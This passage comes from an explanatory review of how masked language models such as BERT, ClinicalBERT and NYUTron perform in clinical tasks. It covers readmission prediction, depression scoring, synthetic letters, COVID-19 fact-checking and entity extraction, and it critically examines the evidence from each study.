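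Matching the records is not always the right standard. If doctors miss heart disease in women or depression in men, the records will understate how common these conditions are in these groups, and a model that reproduces the records will help keep those cases undiagnosed. *Hurtful Words* raises this possibility for the higher rate of heart disease among men in MIMIC-III. To find out how much of the difference is real, researchers need data that do not depend on who received a diagnosis, such as surveys that examine a random sample of people.

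Race adds a further difficulty because it is often a proxy for something else, such as poverty or polluted air. If a disease is more common in one racial group because more of its members have these exposures, the association may be accurate for the population but misleading for a member who has neither. It would also produce the wrong estimate for patients in a country where the groups live under different conditions. For these patients, a model would do better to use the exposures themselves, but clinicians often leave them out of the note.

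## Performance and errors in clinical applications

Most clinical uses of masked language models involve fine-tuning, so a good score may be due as much to the labelled examples as to pre-training. Learning curves, which plot a model's score against the number of labelled examples, can help separate the two effects. If pre-training helped, the model should reach a given score with fewer examples than an identical network that starts from random parameters.

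### Learning curves

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *When BERT meets Bilbo*, plotted these curves for disease classification on two Chinese datasets. One had 51,374 symptom descriptions that patients had posted on a consultation website, covering 805 diseases. The other had 86,663 descriptions by insurance staff, in 44 categories. They fine-tuned a general Chinese BERT on 10% to 100% of the training data and compared it with simpler classifiers, most of which used word counts or averaged word vectors.

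BERT performed much better than the other methods. With 30% of the training data from the first collection, or 40% from the second, it outperformed every other method trained on the full training data. Word counts with specially chosen features worked better only for very rare diseases with one or two training documents each.

Li and colleagues credit BERT's prior knowledge for its success with little data. However, they did not test a BERT with random parameters, and BERT differs from the other classifiers in size and design as well as pre-training, so the curves can't show how much pre-training contributed. The result for very rare diseases can't show this either, because a classifier of this kind treats each disease as an arbitrary category. It needs examples to learn which category corresponds to which disease, even if BERT already associates the symptoms with the disease's name.

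Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, compared a model pre-trained on clinical notes with the same network without pre-training. Their model, NYUTron, is about the size of standard BERT and learned by filling in masked words in 7.25 million notes from a New York hospital system. The main task was to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUC of 75%, while the network without pre-training needed about 100,000.

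This is good evidence that pre-training taught the model something useful for the task, but the source of the text mattered. Models pre-trained on web pages and Wikipedia, with or without biomedical papers, did about as well as the network with random parameters. A model pre-trained on hospital notes from Florida matched NYUTron when both had all the labelled examples, but did worse when both had only 1,000. So part of NYUTron's advantage with few examples may have come from pre-training on notes written in the style of its own hospitals.

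In extracting medical events and treatments from notes, by contrast, NYUTron's F1 was 37% higher than the untrained network's, but only 2% to 4% higher than those of the models pre-trained on non-clinical text. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from general pre-training, so a high extraction score is weak evidence of clinical knowledge.

### Scoring depression from interviews

Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, trained a German BERT to rate the severity of depression. Clinicians in Zurich had interviewed patients using a standard scale that rates symptoms such as poor sleep and suicidal thoughts from 0 to 6. For each symptom, the model predicted the clinicians' rating from the relevant part of the interview. The researchers left out one of the scale's ten items, visible sadness, because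 it depends on more than words.

The model's average error ranged from 0.7 points for inner tension to 1.0 for emotional numbness, roughly half the 1.5 to 1.8 points that would result from always predicting the average rating. Its rounded predictions matched the clinicians' rating 35% to 49% of the time and were within one point 79% to 88% of the time.

Weber and colleagues also report that fine-tuning reduced errors by 75%, counting a prediction as an error if it was more than one point off. The comparison is with the same BERT before fine-tuning, which answered 0 every time. Its output layer was new and had random parameters, so it could not turn whatever BERT had learned into a rating. A fixed answer of 3 would probably have done better. If the ratings were evenly spread from 0 to 6, 3 would be within one point 43% of the time, while 0 was within one point only 25% to 33% of the time.

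The 75% is therefore almost no evidence about what the pre-trained model knew. The study's learning curve rises quickly and levels off after the model has seen 50% to 80% of the data, which confirms that the labelled interviews taught the model a great deal. To measure what pre-training added, the researchers would have had to fine-tune a network with random parameters on the same interviews.

The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. Only 65 of the 126 interviews were real, and they came from 44 patients. The researchers wrote the rest, partly with ChatGPT, to supply examples of uncommon ratings. An interview written to illustrate a rating may be easier to score than a real one. In addition, 21 patients gave two interviews, so the model could train on one and be tested on the other. Weber and colleagues expected this to have little effect because the interviews took place weeks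 apart.

### Refilling words in clinical letters

Some applications use the words the model fills in as their output. Ren, Belkadi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic4Health*, masked words in 204 hospital letters from MIMIC-IV and had language models fill in the blanks. They wanted letters that researchers could share without exposing patients, so a good replacement word had to make sense and preferably differ from the original. They left most medical terms and measurements unmasked. They mainly used ClinicalBERT, without fine-tuning it for the task.

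One letter described a patient who had fallen "from 6 feet, from ladder". ClinicalBERT changed this to "from 6 stairs, from home". Ren and colleagues considered the new wording appropriate to the context, but it changes how the accident happened, which could affect what injuries a doctor looks for. In another letter, the context referred to the left leg, but ClinicalBERT filled a nearby blank with "R ankle" (right ankle).

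The training objective explains both errors, since words such as "left" and "right" fit almost the same sentences. In a synthetic letter, the first error may be harmless because the letter no longer describes a real person. The second error makes the letter contradict itself, and a model trained on many such letters could learn to ignore which side of the body a note refers to.

The study mainly measured quality with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's vectors for their words. When the program masked 40% of the words it was allowed to mask, ClinicalBERT's letters scored 0.90 out of 1, and those from RoBERTa, which had no special clinical training, scored 0.91. BERTScore is unlikely to heavily penalise a switch from "left" to "right", because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

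The researchers also trained software to find medical terms. It reached an F1 of 85.3 when trained on the refilled letters and 85.5 when trained on the originals. But the refilled letters kept most of the original medical terms, so this test depended little on whether the refilled words were correct.

Finally, they had GPT-3.5, an older generative model, play the part of a clinical expert and rate the letters from 0 to 1.

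| Version of the letters | Clinical soundness | Narrative coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.766 | 0.664 |
| Masked, with the blanks left in | 0.611 | 0.418 |
| Refilled by ClinicalBERT | 0.604 | 0.460 |

Filling the blanks made the letters slightly more coherent but no more medically sound. For 29 of the 204 letters, the refilled version received a lower soundness rating than the version with blanks. Ren and colleagues suggest that invented content caused some of these lower ratings, but they still conclude that the letters could replace real ones for some purposes. They leave rating by a panel of clinicians to future work.

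ClinicalBERT was also more reliable at filling in common function words, such as "the" and "of", than nouns, which carry more clinical information. With about a tenth of all tokens masked, the letters had a BERTScore of 0.95 when the masked words were function words and 0.89 when they were nouns. For nouns, 37% of the guesses were unusable, for example because they were punctuation marks or word fragments, compared with 20% for function words.

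### Checking claims about a new disease

Fact-checking is a harder test, because a plausible word is no use if it makes the statement false. Mohr, Wührl and Klinger (2022) collected 300 tweets for *CoVERT* with claims about the causes or effects of COVID-19 and related treatments. For each tweet, three people with degrees in biomedical subjects searched the web for evidence. By majority vote, they decided that the evidence supported 198 claims, refuted 66 and was insufficient to judge the other 36.

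The researchers then turned the claims into fill-in-the-blank questions, following BioLAMA, and recorded how often BERT and BioBERT produced the word or phrase from the tweet.

| Verdict on the claim | BERT, Acc@1 (%) | BERT, Acc@5 (%) | BioBERT, Acc@1 (%) | BioBERT, Acc@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4.60 | 10.79 | 1.59 | 5.56 |
| Refuted | 3.62 | 6.57 | 2.17 | 5.00 |
| Not enough information | 0.00 | 7.07 | 0.00 | 25.18 |

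When a model's guess matches a refuted claim, the model has reproduced a false statement. BERT's first guess did this almost as often as it reproduced a true one, and BioBERT's did it slightly more often. There were only 66 refuted claims, so these differences depend on very few tweets. Mohr and colleagues think BERT did better than BioBERT overall because tweets use everyday language, unlike the research papers BioBERT learned from.

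The models' probabilities did not reliably indicate whether a claim was true either. When the researchers hid the key term in the original tweets, BERT tended to give it a higher probability in supported claims than in refuted ones. But the highest probability for a refuted claim was 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for a supported claim. Accepting only BERT's most confident completions would therefore still have meant accepting false claims.

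Mohr and colleagues also tested BERT as part of a complete fact-checking system. BERT filled in a hidden term in the tweet, and a second model compared the completed sentence with the original to help decide whether the claim was true. In one example, the tweet stated that COVID-19 causes "heart inflammation" in about 70% of people. BERT filled the blank with "inflammation", perhaps because the tweet's next sentence repeats the phrase. The sentence used as evidence was therefore the tweet's own claim without the word "heart", and it still included the unsupported 70%. If BERT restores a claim's original wording, the two sentences will agree whether or not the claim is true.

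The system reached an F1 of 60 with BERT's sentences as evidence. With passages from the web, it at first scored only 46, because its final classifier had been trained on much shorter evidence. After further training on the web passages, it scored 69 with them and 57 with BERT's sentences. The best result came from real evidence, but the test set was small, and two-thirds of the claims in the collection were supported, so guessing "supported" would often be correct.

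BERT and the original BioBERT both predate COVID-19. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for the disease, and Ren and colleagues show that it splits "COVID-19" into four tokens. Any correct completion must have come from the rest of the tweet or from what BERT had learned about other illnesses. These guesses can be right when a new disease resembles older ones, as with a virus that causes fever, but they will miss whatever is different about it. Readers also can't distinguish a confident guess about an unknown disease from one based on thousands of papers.

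More pre-training on recent text could teach the model about a new disease, but medical advice also changes for diseases covered in its earlier training text. A model trained on both old and new papers has learned to predict the words of both, and a prompt without a date does not specify whether it should follow the older or newer advice. Mohr and colleagues warn that even their own verdicts may become outdated. With a system that searches for evidence, developers can update the sources without retraining the model.

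### Encoders and generative models

Generative models can also extract information from notes, usually by writing a list of what they find. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) compared nine generative models with two BERT models on published case reports. The annotations had 113 categories, some of which distinguished confirmed findings from suspected or absent ones, and the patient from other people.

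| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT pre-trained on Wikipedia, fine-tuned | 84.1 |
| BERT pre-trained on clinical records, fine-tuned | 83.6 |
| Best of nine generative models, without fine-tuning | 33.7 |
| Generative model with 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 83.3 |
| Eight generative models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 88.2–91.4 |

Without fine-tuning, these models had only instructions that listed the categories, with no worked examples. A model could understand a sentence and still label it differently from the annotators, so the low score does not show that these models knew little medicine. Fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences taught both kinds of model the annotators' conventions. Medical pre-training gave BERT no advantage here, and the medical generative models were not consistently better than the general ones.

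The larger generative models also scored 5 to 9 points lower when limited to 900 output tokens, which left too little room for their lists. That drop was about as large as their lead over BERT. BERT does not have this problem because it labels words directly in the text.

In English, the differences are smaller. In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, Peng, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned encoders and generative models on five sets of clinical text. In finding items such as problems and treatments, the best generative model averaged an F1 of 89.8, and the two best led the other models by 0.7% to 3.3%. In linking items, such as a drug and how often the patient takes it, generative models led encoders by 1.8% to 6.6%. Size alone does not explain the difference, because one of the encoders had 9 billion parameters and the best generative model had 8 billion.

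Another Japanese study, *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, found instead that none of its generative models beat any of its encoders. On a public test of finding disease names, the best encoder scored 79.4 and the best generative model 69.4. Some of the generative models were older and smaller, which may partly explain the disagreement with Han and colleagues.

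None of these comparisons included the strongest generative models of late 2026, which might need far fewer labelled examples. The cheaper encoders can still match a recent generative model on a narrow task with plenty of labels, as Weng and colleagues found for negation in radiology reports.

Finding a term is often easier than interpreting its context. *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models* (2025) compared six encoders on medication records. A version of ClinicalBERT was best at finding medications, with an F1 of 93.6. Ordinary BERT was best at classifying the context of medication changes, but it got every aspect of the context right for only 31% of medications. A hospital that looked only at the first score would overestimate how well the software could interpret its patients' prescriptions.

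### A trial in a working hospital

Few of these results come from live use. One exception is a trial of NYUTron from January to April 2022, in which the model processed discharge notes at the New York hospitals as soon as doctors signed them. The trial was non-interventional, so the predictions were not used to change patients' care.

Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a return within 30 days. NYUTron flagged 82.3% of these in advance, but only 20.6% of the patients it flagged came back. By these figures, it flagged about 13,000 discharges, or 45% of the total, and more than 10,000 of the flags were false alarms. Its AUC was 78.7%, close to its 80.2% on notes written after its training data. It had scored 84.1% on notes from the same period as the training data, so testing only on those would have overstated its performance in use.

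Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the returns that NYUTron had predicted and judged 61 of them unplanned and 27 preventable. If those 100 cases were typical, only about one flag in 18 identified a patient whose return the hospital could have prevented. NYUTron also assigned a much higher average probability to planned returns (82%) than to unplanned ones (32%). Perhaps the notes for planned returns often mentioned the next admission, in which case the predictions were partly based on a doctor's plan rather than on the likely course of an illness.

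The trial showed that a masked language model can run inside a hospital's record system and keep most of its accuracy. It did not measure whether patients' health improved, and neither did the studies of depression scores, synthetic letters, fact-checking and extraction. Jiang and colleagues say the ultimate test must be randomised trials in which staff act on the predictions. They also warn that doctors could rely too much on the predictions. NYUTron's accuracy varied between departments, between patient groups and from month to month, so a hospital would have to keep checking its accuracy after such a trial.

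### When a wrong guess matters

The harm an error does depends largely on how staff respond to the model's output. If NYUTron's flags led to a phone call after discharge, 10,000 false alarms in four months would waste staff time but harm few patients. The same errors would keep thousands of people in hospital unnecessarily if doctors delayed discharge for flagged patients. Failing to flag a patient who later returns is more serious if staff assume that unflagged patients are safe.

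Many errors are acceptable when a model searches an archive for patients who might qualify for a study, provided that someone reads each record before contacting the patient. Some errors are also acceptable when a model extracts data for research, if the researchers measure the error rate and the errors do not fall mainly on one group of patients. In both cases, a reader can check the model's labels against the original note.

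A word the model fills in is harder to check than one copied from the source. Replacing function words in a practice letter for students carries little risk. In a real patient's record, it is unsafe to have the model fill in the side of the body, a dose, an allergy or the word "no", because a wrong answer may fit the sentence as well as the right one. Masked-token probabilities are also unsuitable as the only evidence for a health claim, especially one about a new disease. A model's depression scores could help a clinician follow a patient's progress between appointments, but its rating of suicidal thoughts was off by more than one point 17% of the time, which is too often to rely on it for deciding who needs urgent help.
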